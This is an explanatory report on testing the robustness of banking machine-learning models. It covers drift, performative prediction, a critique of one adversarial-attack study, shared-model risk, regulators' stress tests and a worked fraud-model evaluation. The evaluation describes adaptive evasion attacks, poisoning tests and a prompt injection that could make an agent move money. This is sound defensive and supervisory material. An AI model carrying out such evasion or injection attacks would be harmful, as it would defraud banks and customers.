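Governments sent people money and lenders let borrowers postpone payments, so the expected missed payments did not come. Federal Reserve figures show that the share of credit-card debt in arrears at US banks fell from about 2.7% in early 2020 to about 1.6% in mid-2021. In the first quarter of 2021, insured banks took back a net $14.5 billion of the money they had set aside for loan losses. Bank managers adjust their models' forecasts by hand, so the models were not responsible for the whole error, but the relationship they had learned between unemployment and default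 clearly no longer held.

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about a third of the banks surveyed said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse.

Retraining on the newest data would not have been safe. A model trained only on data from 2020 and 2021 could have learned that losing a job hardly affects repayment, and would then have underestimated defaults once the support ended.

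### Outcomes that the bank never sees

Drift is harder to detect when a model's decisions determine which outcomes the lender observes. A lender sees repayments only from applicants it approves. Suppose its model predicts that 20% of self-employed applicants in one trade will default, and the lender refuses them all. If the true rate is 6%, the lender's new repayment data will not correct the mistake, and its figures on approved loans may still look excellent.

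The lender can find out by approving some of these applicants at random. If it lends to 200 and 12 default, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 10%, which rules out 20%. At $4,000 per default, the test costs $48,000, less the interest from those who repay. Lenders often try to avoid this cost by using data on similar approved applicants to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. This works only if the two groups do not differ in important ways missing from the data, which the lender cannot check using approved applicants alone.

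The same problem affects fraud screening. If a bank blocks 10,000 payments a month, it can let a random 1% through and wait for customers' reports. If 40 of those 100 turn out to be fraudulent, then probably about 4,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and the rest were legitimate. The bank pays for the 40 frauds. It could limit this expense by sampling only small payments, but it would then learn nothing about large ones. Without a sample like this, the bank may also retrain its model on data that lacks the most obvious frauds, because the old model blocked them.

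### Customers who adapt to the score

People change their behaviour when they learn what a model rewards. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which defines a prediction as performative if making it changes the thing it predicts.

Suppose a lender raises the income it requires by $1,000. Applicants respond by overstating their incomes by another $500, so the lender's retrained model raises the requirement by another $500. Applicants then add $250, and so on. The requirement settles $2,000 above where it started. But if applicants responded to every $1,000 increase by overstating their incomes by another $1,200, each increase would be larger than the last and the requirement would never settle.

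Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε (epsilon) here stand for how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. For losses of a suitably regular shape, repeated retraining settles if

ε < γ / β

where γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β (beta) how quickly the loss's gradient changes as the data or the model change. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated applicants who adjusted features such as their use of available credit, starting from real credit records. Retraining settled when applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly.

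A model that has settled may still not be the best choice. It has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, but applicants might exaggerate less under another model, and the lender might lose less money overall. The lender cannot find this out by testing both models on last year's applications, because those applicants were responding to last year's model.

### Do attacks do more damage in bad times?

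Changed conditions could also make attacks more effective. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested this on Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015, divided using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move over the next month. The study counted periods with a VIX below 15 as calm (166,027 loans) and those above 20 as stressed (100,976 loans), and left out the loans in between.

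Baviskar then used the same settings to train a separate model for each period with LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees. The test for both models was a ten-step PGD attack on 2,000 test loans, with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

| Measure | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC without an attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| Fall in accuracy | 40.5 points | 38.2 points |
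| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |
| Rise in share of defaults missed, median threshold | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |

The attacks reduced AUC by 0.0446 in the calm period and 0.0877 in the stressed one. Baviskar concludes from the ratio of these figures that attacks did 1.97 times as much damage under stress. But accuracy and expected loss deteriorated slightly more in the calm period, so the conclusion depends on which measure a bank cares about. The near-tripling in missed defaults comes from about 15 extra loans in one test set and five in the other.

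The perfect AUC without an attack is a serious warning sign. Nobody can predict perfectly which borrowers will default, and Baviskar's other credit experiment that month started from an AUC of 0.735. Baviskar attributes the result to features that separate defaulters from other borrowers very well. Most likely, some of these features record events after the loan was made, such as money recovered from defaulters. If so, the attack altered information that no lender has when deciding whether to lend.

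Other figures cannot be right as described. One threshold supposedly flags the riskiest 10% of loans, or 200 out of 2,000. The stressed test set contained 364 defaults, so the threshold must have missed at least 45% of them, but Baviskar reports that it missed 5.5%. The attack is also poorly suited to tree models because it estimates the gradient by changing each feature by 0.0001, which usually leaves a tree's score unchanged.

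The comparison also does not isolate the effect of stress. The calm model had about 64% more training data, which may have made it more robust. The United States was not in recession in either year, and default rates in the two samples were almost the same, at 17.4% and 18.2%. Baviskar says the pattern held across several runs but gives no range of results.

The idea is still plausible, because in bad times more applicants may score close to the lender's cut-off, where a small false answer is enough to change the decision. If an applicant can shift a score by 0.02, and the share of applicants within 0.02 of the cut-off rises from 3% to 8%, the number who could profit from lying more than doubles. A bank can count these applicants in its own records from good and bad years. The study is flawed and covers only one dataset, so the bank should not use 1.97 as an estimate, but the study is a reason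 to make this count and to repeat attack tests on data from a recession.

### Why tests at one firm miss failures across many

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same vendor's model with the same cut-off, the chance is one in ten. Each lender would measure the same 10% error rate in both cases, so testing at a single lender could not reveal the difference.

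The wider argument that shared AI could endanger the financial system has four premises:

1. Many firms rely on the same vendors, data or base models (large general models that firms adapt to their own purposes).
2. A flaw in a shared component causes errors in the same cases at the same time.
3. Firms act on those errors in similar ways.
4. Their combined actions cause harm that one firm acting alone would not.

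There is good evidence that firms share AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those named. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) identifies heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers as a source of operational risk. Errors at firms that share a supplier are also likely to coincide, unless a firm's own adjustments happen to remove the flaw.

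The clearest example of the combined harm comes from 2007, before most of today's AI. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple share-trading strategy of a kind that many funds used. It lost nearly 7% in three days and recovered most of that on the fourth. They suggest that one or more large funds sold quickly, which pushed prices against other funds with similar holdings. The funds had reached similar strategies independently from similar data, so a register of model vendors would not have revealed the danger.

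The main objection is to the third premise, because firms use the same output differently. One bank may block a payment that another only checks by text message, and lenders add their own data and choose their own cut-offs. These differences do reduce the danger. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, for instance, crashes became much rarer once each trading agent had its own timetable.

But lenders that differ only partly still share a lot of risk. Suppose each of the five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, with half of its mistakes coming from the shared model and the other half independent. About 5% of good applicants would then be refused by all five, 5,000 times as many as if the mistakes were fully independent. Shared models need not cause shared failures, but only a comparison of decisions across firms can show how much the firms' mistakes overlap. Nobody has published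 such a comparison for the main uses of AI in finance.

### Cyberattacks and model failure in the official warnings

In mid-2026, European and British authorities issued strong warnings about AI, mostly concerning criminals using it to break into computer systems. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a formal warning on 7 July. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), its board had raised the rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June.

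The ESRB's accompanying note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), explains that the most advanced models can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Banks that used to have weeks to repair a flaw may now have only hours. A flaw in widely used software or at a common supplier could expose many banks at once. This danger would exist even if no bank used AI, so the "severe" rating is not evidence about the reliability of credit or fraud models.

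The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) discusses the two problems separately. It sets out three scenarios for cyberattacks. In the middle one, large firms strengthen their defences, but trouble at a shared supplier still disrupts several of them at once. A rushed repair can also cause an outage without any attacker. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gives the example of the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024.

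The Bank describes the other risks of advanced AI, including trading agents that respond to news in similar ways, as "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative". According to the Bank, trading firms so far use autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work, but they may give it more control if it starts to outperform older models. Breeden warns that agents reacting alike could amplify price swings, and raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading.

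Faster repairs and better backups would do little about such agents, because their software could be working as designed. Still, the same supplier can be a source of both problems. The Bank notes that if firms come to depend on a few AI companies for their cyber defences, that dependence could create a new concentration of risk.

### System-wide stress tests

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests for market shocks caused by automated systems, as reported in BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs.

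The Bank of England has several exercises finished, under way or planned, but most concern outages and cyberattacks. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the 2026 test, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) covers the plans for 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes a possible market-wide exercise.

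| Exercise | Scenario | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Held in October |
| CORST 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | Under way; findings due in summer 2027 |
| Exercise for authorities | Simultaneous cyber incidents involving advanced AI | Scheduled for December |
| CORST 2027 | Operational disruption linked to advanced AI | Planned |
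| Project Logos | Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market | Experimental |
| Next system-wide exploratory scenario | Turmoil caused by AI is one option | Undecided |

Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, told the Treasury Committee in July that the cyber tests would probably need to put more weight on many firms failing at once. That would be useful for a supplier outage, where the service visibly stops. It may be less useful when a shared credit model makes the same wrong decisions everywhere, because every service keeps running and there is no outage to reveal the problem.

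Project Logos comes closest to testing how AI's own decisions could cause trouble. The Bank is working on it with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. According to Breeden, Germany's Bundesbank is also involved in the experiments, which aim to identify which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Their results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use. The exploratory scenario could bring in real firms, since banks, insurers and funds say in these exercises how they would respond to a shock and to each other. But it too could leave out the firms' models if managers simply describe what they would do.

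A supervisor could measure shared errors more directly by sending the same 1,000 invented loan applications to every large lender and comparing the decisions. Some would describe unusual but sound borrowers, or conditions missing from all the lenders' training data. The supervisor would need to adapt the applications to each lender's form and supply matching credit-bureau records. It would also have to keep the decisions confidential, because a fraudster could exploit a list of mistakes that every lender makes.

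## How a robustness evaluation is run

A robustness evaluation should end in a decision to release a system, restrict its use or reject it. It has seven steps:

1. Name the decision the system makes and the harm a wrong decision does.
2. State the attacker's aim, knowledge, access and budget.
3. Agree on the feasible set with people who know the business.
4. Choose the attacks, including some designed to get round the system's defences.
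5. Measure performance on untouched and attacked data.
6. Compare the results with limits set before the tests.
7. Fix the weaknesses, test again and keep a record.

Suppose a bank follows these steps to evaluate a new fraud model for online card payments. The model is a tree ensemble, and a separate rule blocks any card after three payments in an hour.

### The harm and the attacker

The bank screens two million online payments a month, including 2,000 attempted thefts of $150 each. It refunds the victims, so it loses $150 on every theft it approves. Blocking a legitimate payment costs it $5.

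A claim that the model is robust means little unless the bank states which attackers it is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a stated attacker, nobody can prove a claim of robustness wrong. The bank's main attacker is a thief who has bought stolen card details and wants a payment approved. The thief sees only whether each payment goes through and can try ten times before the bank locks the card. The bank also considers a former employee who has a copy of the model and can search it for weaknesses without limit.

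The bank assumes that both attackers know about its limit of three payments an hour, because a thief can discover it by trying to make a fourth. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers know how a defence works, except for secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can work out by querying the system. The bank's daily random choice of payments for manual review meets both conditions.

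### What the thief can change

Fraud analysts and payment staff define the feasible set. The thief can choose the shop, the time and the amount, and can split the theft into several payments, but must end up with goods worth $150. The thief cannot change the card's earlier history or use the security key stored on the cardholder's phone. If the thief makes three payments of $50, the testing software has to update every field that depends on them, such as the number of payments that day.

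Testers can agree on these rules but fail to enforce them. Baviskar, for example, rules out changes to audited fields but describes the attack's software for preventing such changes as optional.

### The attacks and their results

The testers take 1,000 thefts from the month after the training data end and try to get each one approved. They start with random feasible changes. Then they prepare changes using a copy of the model that was trained on data an outsider could get. In another attack, they make up to ten tries on the real model and adjust their changes after each refusal. To imitate the former employee, they run a program that searches for changes the real model will approve, with no limit on tries.

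None of these attacks targets the hourly rule, so the testers add an adaptive attack. They ask how a thief who knew the rule would get round it, and change the ten-try program to spread its payments over several hours.

| Test | Thefts approved, out of 1,000 | Monthly loss if every thief did this |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 200 | $60,000 |
| Random changes | 220 | $66,000 |
| Changes prepared on a copy | 280 | $84,000 |
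| Up to ten tries | 310 | $93,000 |
| Either of the previous two attacks | 350 | $105,000 |
| Up to ten tries, adapted to the hourly rule | 520 | $156,000 |
| Full knowledge of the model | 700 | $210,000 |

The "either" row counts a theft if at least one of the two attacks gets it approved. Carlini and colleagues recommend this record-by-record count because different attacks succeed on different records. Reporting only the more successful attack would give 310 and leave out 40 thefts that only the other attack got approved.

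A robustness evaluation needs a targeted search for failures because random tests can easily miss rare ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who looks for one may find it quickly.

### Limits set beforehand

The bank has to choose its own limits. FS-ISAC's framework, for instance, makes no recommendations on risk tolerance because the right level depends on the firm and the use. Respondents quoted in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) found this hard, and asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is necessary, and whether a model that does as well as a person is ready for use.

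Before the tests, the fictional bank sets three limits:

- On untouched data, the model may approve at most 22% of thefts and block at most 0.25% of honest payments.
- If every thief used the best attack available with ten tries, the bank could lose at most $120,000 a month. The upper end of the 95% confidence range has to be below this limit.
- For any type of shop with at least 50 thefts in the sample, the model may approve at most half of them under attack.

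The bank sets no limit for the attacker with full knowledge. It uses that result to decide how closely to guard the model file.

On untouched data, the model approves 20% of thefts and blocks 0.2% of honest payments, so it passes that test. Ordinary attacks get 35% of thefts approved, and the upper end of the range is about 38%, or $114,000 in losses. The model would have met the loss limit if the testers had stopped there. But the adaptive attack causes $156,000 in losses, which exceeds the limit, so the model fails.

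### Repair, retest and decision

The testers trace the failure to the one-hour window, and the bank changes the rule to count payments over 24 hours. The new rule blocks 0.24% of honest payments instead of 0.2%, which adds about 800 false alarms and $4,000 in costs a month.

The testers design a new attack for the new rule, because the bank built that rule to stop the old attack. They also use 1,000 thefts from a later month, in case the bank has fitted the rule too closely to the first sample. Together, the attacks limited to ten tries get 360 thefts approved. The loss is $108,000, with an upper end of about $117,000, so the model meets the loss limit.

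The new rule would save $48,000 a month if every thief adapted, so it pays for itself if more than one in twelve adapts, assuming it has no effect on those who don't. This calculation matters because, as Carlini and colleagues note, any loss of ordinary performance may be unacceptable when attacks are rare and cost little.

The model still exceeds the limit for one type of shop. Of the 80 thefts that involve gift cards, 60 get through. The bank therefore uses the model only for other payments. Cardholders have to confirm gift-card purchases in their banking app, and the testers attack that step too before the bank relies on it. If the total loss had stayed above $120,000, the bank would have rejected the model.

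The record includes the model version, the threshold, the data, the attack code and its settings, the attacks that failed, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Another team should be able to rerun the tests from the record. Carlini and colleagues mention researchers who spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them.

### How evaluations mislead

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance in 2019, other researchers were quickly breaking most newly published defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks designed for thirteen published defences, all of which were weaker than their developers had reported. Adaptive attacks have since also defeated most published defences for language models, including some that had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

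One common mistake is to use an attack that is too weak. Some defences hide the gradient without making the model any safer. If a bank rounds every fraud score to the nearest tenth, for example, gradient attacks fail as they do on tree ensembles, but a thief who tries larger changes can still succeed. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks:

- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
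- An attack with full knowledge should do better than one that sees only outputs.
- A larger budget should produce more successes.
- Doubling the search time should make no difference, because the search should already have found what it can.

Baviskar's credit experiment does not clearly pass the first check, because AUC was 0.658 under both the one-step and the ten-step attack. This may be harmless, since extra steps add little when the budget is small and the gradient barely changes direction. An attack that needs only the model's outputs would help determine whether it is.

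Carlini and colleagues expect any attack to succeed every time once its budget is large enough. That does not hold when attacks are restricted to a feasible set, because a thief may be unable to disguise some thefts however large the budget. Testers can lift the feasibility rules for one run. If the attack still fails often with a large budget, the search program probably has a fault.

Testers can also choose a budget that flatters the model. In the first round of the bank's tests, the adaptive attack gets 260 thefts approved with one try, 390 with three and 520 with ten. A bank that reported only the one-try result would announce a loss of $78,000 and release the model. It should report the whole curve, or the smallest budget that works for each theft:

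smallest budget = the minimum of D(x, x′) over all x′ that fool the model

D measures the attacker's effort to turn x into x′, in this case the number of tries. The number of tries within which half of the thefts succeed is between four and ten, and the bank can compare it with the number of tries at which it locks the card.

A third mistake is to test a defence only on the attack it was built for. Baviskar trained a network on PGD examples and then used PGD to measure the improvement. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a test probably overstates robustness. They also advise against relying on FGSM alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

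AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings, helps evaluators avoid some of these mistakes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack and describes it as a response to the 2019 advice. But AutoAttack limits changes to an input only by mathematical distance, so a bank would have to add its own rules about which changes are feasible. Fixed attacks also can't adapt to a defence their designers had never seen.

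One claim in the 2019 guidance does not carry over well to finance. Carlini and colleagues write that a model that fails under small, distance-limited changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. That is plausible for photographs, but a credit model may fail badly when a tester edits credit-bureau records and still be safe from applicants, who can't edit them. Carlini and colleagues also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could satisfy all of it.

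### What to test and when to repeat it

| Stage | Tests | Events that trigger a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Compare with the original model on trusted records; search for hidden triggers; retrain without suspect data | New training data, a new data supplier |
| Deployment and decision | Feasible and adaptive attacks; prompt injection; forged faces and documents; losses at the actual threshold | A supplier's model update, a new tool or permission, a changed threshold |
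| Operation with monitoring and feedback | Drift checks; random approval of some blocked cases; planted test cases to see whether staff respond; a practice shutdown | An incident, a drift alarm, a new type of fraud |

A bank that retrains its fraud model every week can't repeat every attack each time, but it can automatically run a short set of known attacks on each version and commission new adaptive attacks twice a year and after any major change. When the bank gives a language model a new permission, it needs to fully test every route by which an attacker could exploit that permission, because a prompt injection that used to produce a wrong summary may now move money.

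After an incident, the bank should reproduce the attack, add it to the set of automatic tests and try it on its other models. It should do the same after a near miss, because an attack that an alert analyst stopped may succeed on a busier day.

Updates by suppliers are harder to handle because the bank may not know about them. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers continuously update large models and that users can't see the changes. A bank can ask in its contract for notice of updates and a fixed version. It can also send the system the same 200 test messages every day. If two messages usually fool the system but ten do one morning, the bank should restrict its use and find out what changed.

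The same respondents noted that firms often test a model alone and then link it to others in a chain of agents. Firms should therefore test the whole chain whenever any model in it is updated.

### Four kinds of test

"Stress-testing" in the FCA's summary covers hostile inputs, changing markets and cybersecurity threats. Different people in a bank usually test these, and their results measure different things.

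| Kind of test | Who does it | What they test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Experts independent of the model's builders | The model, its data and its intended use | A judgement on whether the model is fit for use, often with conditions |
| Red teaming | People who play the attacker | A whole application or organisation, including its staff | Examples of successful attacks and how they worked |
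| Penetration testing | Security specialists | Networks, software and logins | A list of security flaws, ranked by severity |
| Stress testing | Risk staff or supervisors | A portfolio, a firm or a market | Losses or disruption under a chosen scenario |

At the fictional bank, a penetration tester might find that the fraud model's scoring service accepts unlimited requests from a partner's website. A red team could use the flaw to learn which payments pass and then steal $150. Validators would measure how many thefts the flaw makes possible and whether the model is still fit for use. A stress test would estimate the loss if a gang did the same throughout December.

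A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists but usually doesn't show how common it is. If a team gets three of five test payments approved, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A clean penetration test is even weaker evidence about the model, because a thief can fool the model through the ordinary checkout page without breaking into anything.

### Threat-led tests of live systems

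The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test large financial firms against realistic cyberattacks. The European Central Bank published a similar framework for the EU, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, specialists first study which criminals or states might attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates them on the firm's live systems, and only a few managers know about the test. Afterwards, the red team and the firm's defenders review what happened, and the firm plans fixes.

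A test under either framework could include an AI model that supports an important service, such as payments. But individual results are confidential, and the Bank's public summaries of CBEST cover problems such as weak passwords, poor access controls and slow detection. They do not show whether any red team has tried to manipulate a model's decisions. A team trying to reach the payment system may also avoid a fraud model and so learn little about it.

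Live tests can show things that a test on a copy cannot, such as whether analysts respond to an alert at 3 a.m. and whether anyone knows how to switch the model off. But fake payments that the bank approves can distort customers' histories and the next round of training, as undetected thefts do. The bank therefore has to keep a list of the test payments, hidden from the model, and remove those payments before retraining it. Poisoning tests belong on a copy, where a mistake does not affect real customers.

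### What regulators' programmes have found so far

The FCA runs AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. Advai, a London AI-testing company, provides technical help. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. The FCA (2026) then announced a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and GoCardless. This group began testing in April, and its projects include payments by agents, money-laundering detection and KYC checks, so the programme covers much of the attack surface. Testing is due to finish by the end of the year, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

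On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, based partly on the live tests, in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples focus on consumer protection, governance and operational resilience. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the regulator sees a risk of firms depending too much on their AI suppliers. A bank can use such examples to improve its procedures, but it could compare its model with others only if the evaluation included attack results.

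In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, ran a pilot in 2025 that paired 17 organisations, including Standard Chartered, with 16 testing firms. The published lessons are mostly about method, such as examining the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and checking the work of any language model used as a judge. In July 2025 the foundation opened a permanent sandbox that covers agents and prompt injection, among other subjects.

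The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, ran the first of several rounds of generative AI tests from early 2025 to October 2025, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025). The best-known results are time savings. The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* says that banks prepared suspicious transaction reports 30% to 80% faster and cut document processing from a day to about five minutes. Neither figure measures robustness, because a system that drafts reports quickly could still leave out the same suspicious transfer every time. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) covers ways to reduce invented answers, which is more relevant to robustness, although no attacker is involved.

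The second round is more relevant. The HKMA (2025) chose 27 projects from 20 banks, and several of the projects simulate attacks to test defences against deepfake fraud. Trials began in early 2026, according to Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office.

In August 2026, the HKMA and the regulators of securities, insurance and pensions announced the first cohort of a wider programme, GenA.I. Sandbox++ (HKMA, *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*). The MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) lists 36 projects from 30 institutions, including Bank of China (Hong Kong), Bank of East Asia and AXA. The main focus is on agents that open accounts, make payments and handle insurance claims. Trials were due to start later in the year, so findings about these agents are unlikely before 2027.

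Some of the Hong Kong projects use one AI system to check another. If both run on the same supplier's model, they may miss the same forged claims, just as lenders that share a model may refuse the same creditworthy applicants. Testers should therefore attack the two systems together, using forgeries designed to fool both.

All of these programmes depend on firms that applied to take part, and these may be better prepared than other firms. Firms may also hesitate to reveal failures to their own supervisor. Respondents asked the FCA to keep live testing separate from supervision for this or a similar reason, while Hong Kong expects participants to submit a final report to their regulators (Insurance Authority, 2026).

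### What banks cannot publish

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and trained models so that others can find mistakes in an evaluation. A bank can rarely do this. Its test data describe real customers, whose privacy the law protects. Publishing a threshold or a list of successful attacks would help thieves, at least until the bank fixed the weakness. Contracts may also forbid a bank from revealing how a supplier's model works or how it performed.

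Zeng and colleagues say that others can't directly reproduce work on financial AI partly because its data and operating conditions are private. Researchers therefore keep reusing a few public datasets, some of which are old. A common benchmark has to specify the changes a thief could make, and the best-known card dataset is a poor basis for one because its fields are anonymous.

Banks could share more than they do now without exposing customers. They could publish feasibility rules, such as which fields an applicant controls and how those fields depend on each other, or release attack code that contains no customer data. They could also publish details of a weakness once every affected bank had fixed it.

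A laboratory could also send the same attack program to twenty banks. Each would run it on its own systems and return only the number of attempts, successes and false alarms, and the amount of money lost. The laboratory would never see a customer record, but it would have to trust each bank's choice of test cases. A bank that left out the frauds that are hardest to detect would get a better score, so an independent reviewer would need to inspect the test cases inside the bank.

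## Who validates and who answers for the result in United States banks

A robustness test has no effect unless someone at the bank can act on the result. US banks divide these responsibilities among the people who build and use a model, independent staff who check it, internal auditors and the board. Federal regulators described the division in detail in 2011. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a looser version that excludes language models and AI agents.

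### Who does what

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7. The table lists the duties it describes, with examples from the fictional bank's card-fraud model.

| Who | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner in the business | Answers for the model's use and performance | The head of card fraud submits the model for review |
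| Developers | Build, test and document the model | Data scientists record which frauds it tends to miss |
| Validators and other risk-control staff | Check the model independently and restrict its use if necessary | A validator commissions attacks and sets conditions for launch |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the whole system of controls works | An auditor picks 20 models and confirms that each had its review on time |
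| Senior management | Appoints competent staff and makes sure someone fixes the problems | The chief risk officer settles a dispute about the launch |
| Board of directors | Bears ultimate responsibility and decides how much model risk to accept | Directors learn that three major models have unrepaired weaknesses |

Users can't be the only check on a model, because they are less likely to question results that benefit them. A manager with a lending target will complain about a credit model that declines too many applicants, but may not mention one that approves too many. Auditors who help validate a model shouldn't assess the bank's validation system afterwards, because they would be assessing their own work.

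### A weakness found just before launch

Effective challenge is critical review by people with the skill, independence and authority to have a model changed or stopped. It matters most when a review produces an unwelcome result.

Suppose the validator at the fictional bank finds that thieves can evade the new fraud model by spreading their payments over several hours. The repair will take six weeks. The head of card fraud wants to launch now, before the Christmas rush, because the bank loses $80,000 a month to ordinary thieves with the old model and would lose $60,000 with the new one. Waiting would cost about $28,000. The validator replies that the bank would lose $156,000 a month with the new model if every thief spread out payments this way.

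These figures don't settle the dispute, because nobody has tried the attack on the old model. Say the validator does so, and the old model's loss rises from $80,000 to $90,000. If a is the share of thieves who use the attack, the two models lose the same amount when

60,000 + 96,000a = 80,000 + 10,000a

which gives a ≈ 0.23. The new model is better if fewer than about 23% of thieves adapt. If the attack raised the old model's loss to $160,000 instead, the new model would be better however many thieves adapted, and delaying it would protect nobody.

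The validator could also agree to a launch with conditions. Cardholders might have to confirm the third payment in a day, and the approval might expire on 15 January unless the repaired model has passed a new test. This would fit the 2011 guidance, under which a bank should either not use a model with significant deficiencies or use it only under very tight constraints until the bank has resolved them.

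The challenge would fail if the validator's bonus depended on the launch date, if nobody on the team could write the attack, or if the head of card fraud could ignore the result. In 2011 the agencies suggested that a bank could show its validators' influence by pointing to models that changed because of their work. An auditor could count how many of last year's reviews led to a change. A count of zero might mean that the developers are excellent or that the validators avoid arguments, so the auditor should read the files on the riskiest models.

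The 2026 guidance allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, but the bank should give more attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The head of card fraud could try to use this exception, but it is for unfinished reviews, and this review has already found a weakness.

### Attack tests need both teams

Validators can restrict a model, but many of them trained in statistics and have never tried to break one. Security staff know how to attack a system, and they usually send their reports to the people who repair software rather than to validators.

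If the security team works alone, the fraud model's weakness may be one of 200 flaws on a list that no validator reads, and the model stays approved. Validators working without the security team may choose a weak attack and approve a model that a stronger attack would have fooled, just as a test with ordinary PGD would have passed most of the manipulated company accounts.

The validators should probably be responsible for the test, while the security team builds the attacks and fraud analysts supply the feasible set. The validators would set the limits beforehand, check that the attacks were strong enough and decide what happens to the model. The 2011 guidance describes a similar arrangement for outside experts, in which the bank agrees on the scope of work in writing and someone inside the bank must be able to understand and evaluate the results. If the security team also designed one of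 the defences, somebody else should attack it.

The best way to fix a problem with an agent is often to narrow its permissions in the payment software. A validator who can restrict the model but not those permissions might have to choose between switching the agent off and accepting the risk. The bank should therefore let validators set conditions on permissions too.

### What the 2026 guidance left out

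The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, so all three main federal bank regulators used it. They replaced it on 17 April 2026 with a new text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new text also replaces a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC states in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring at the same time.

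The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. This is a real change, because banks had treated the 2011 guidance as close to compulsory. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, notes that the Government Accountability Office found the 2011 guidance to be legally a rule. Under the new guidance, regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

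The table compares the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text that replaced it.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests should show that a model is "robust and stable" | No mention |
| Changed inputs | Sensitivity analysis where appropriate, and tests of extreme values | No mention |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
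| Power to stop a model | Control staff should have authority to restrict its use | Reviewers should have the standing to bring about changes |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No mention |
| Bought models | The vendor should supply evidence and test results | The bank should understand the model, but may not receive its code or data |
| Generative AI and agents | No mention | Outside the guidance |

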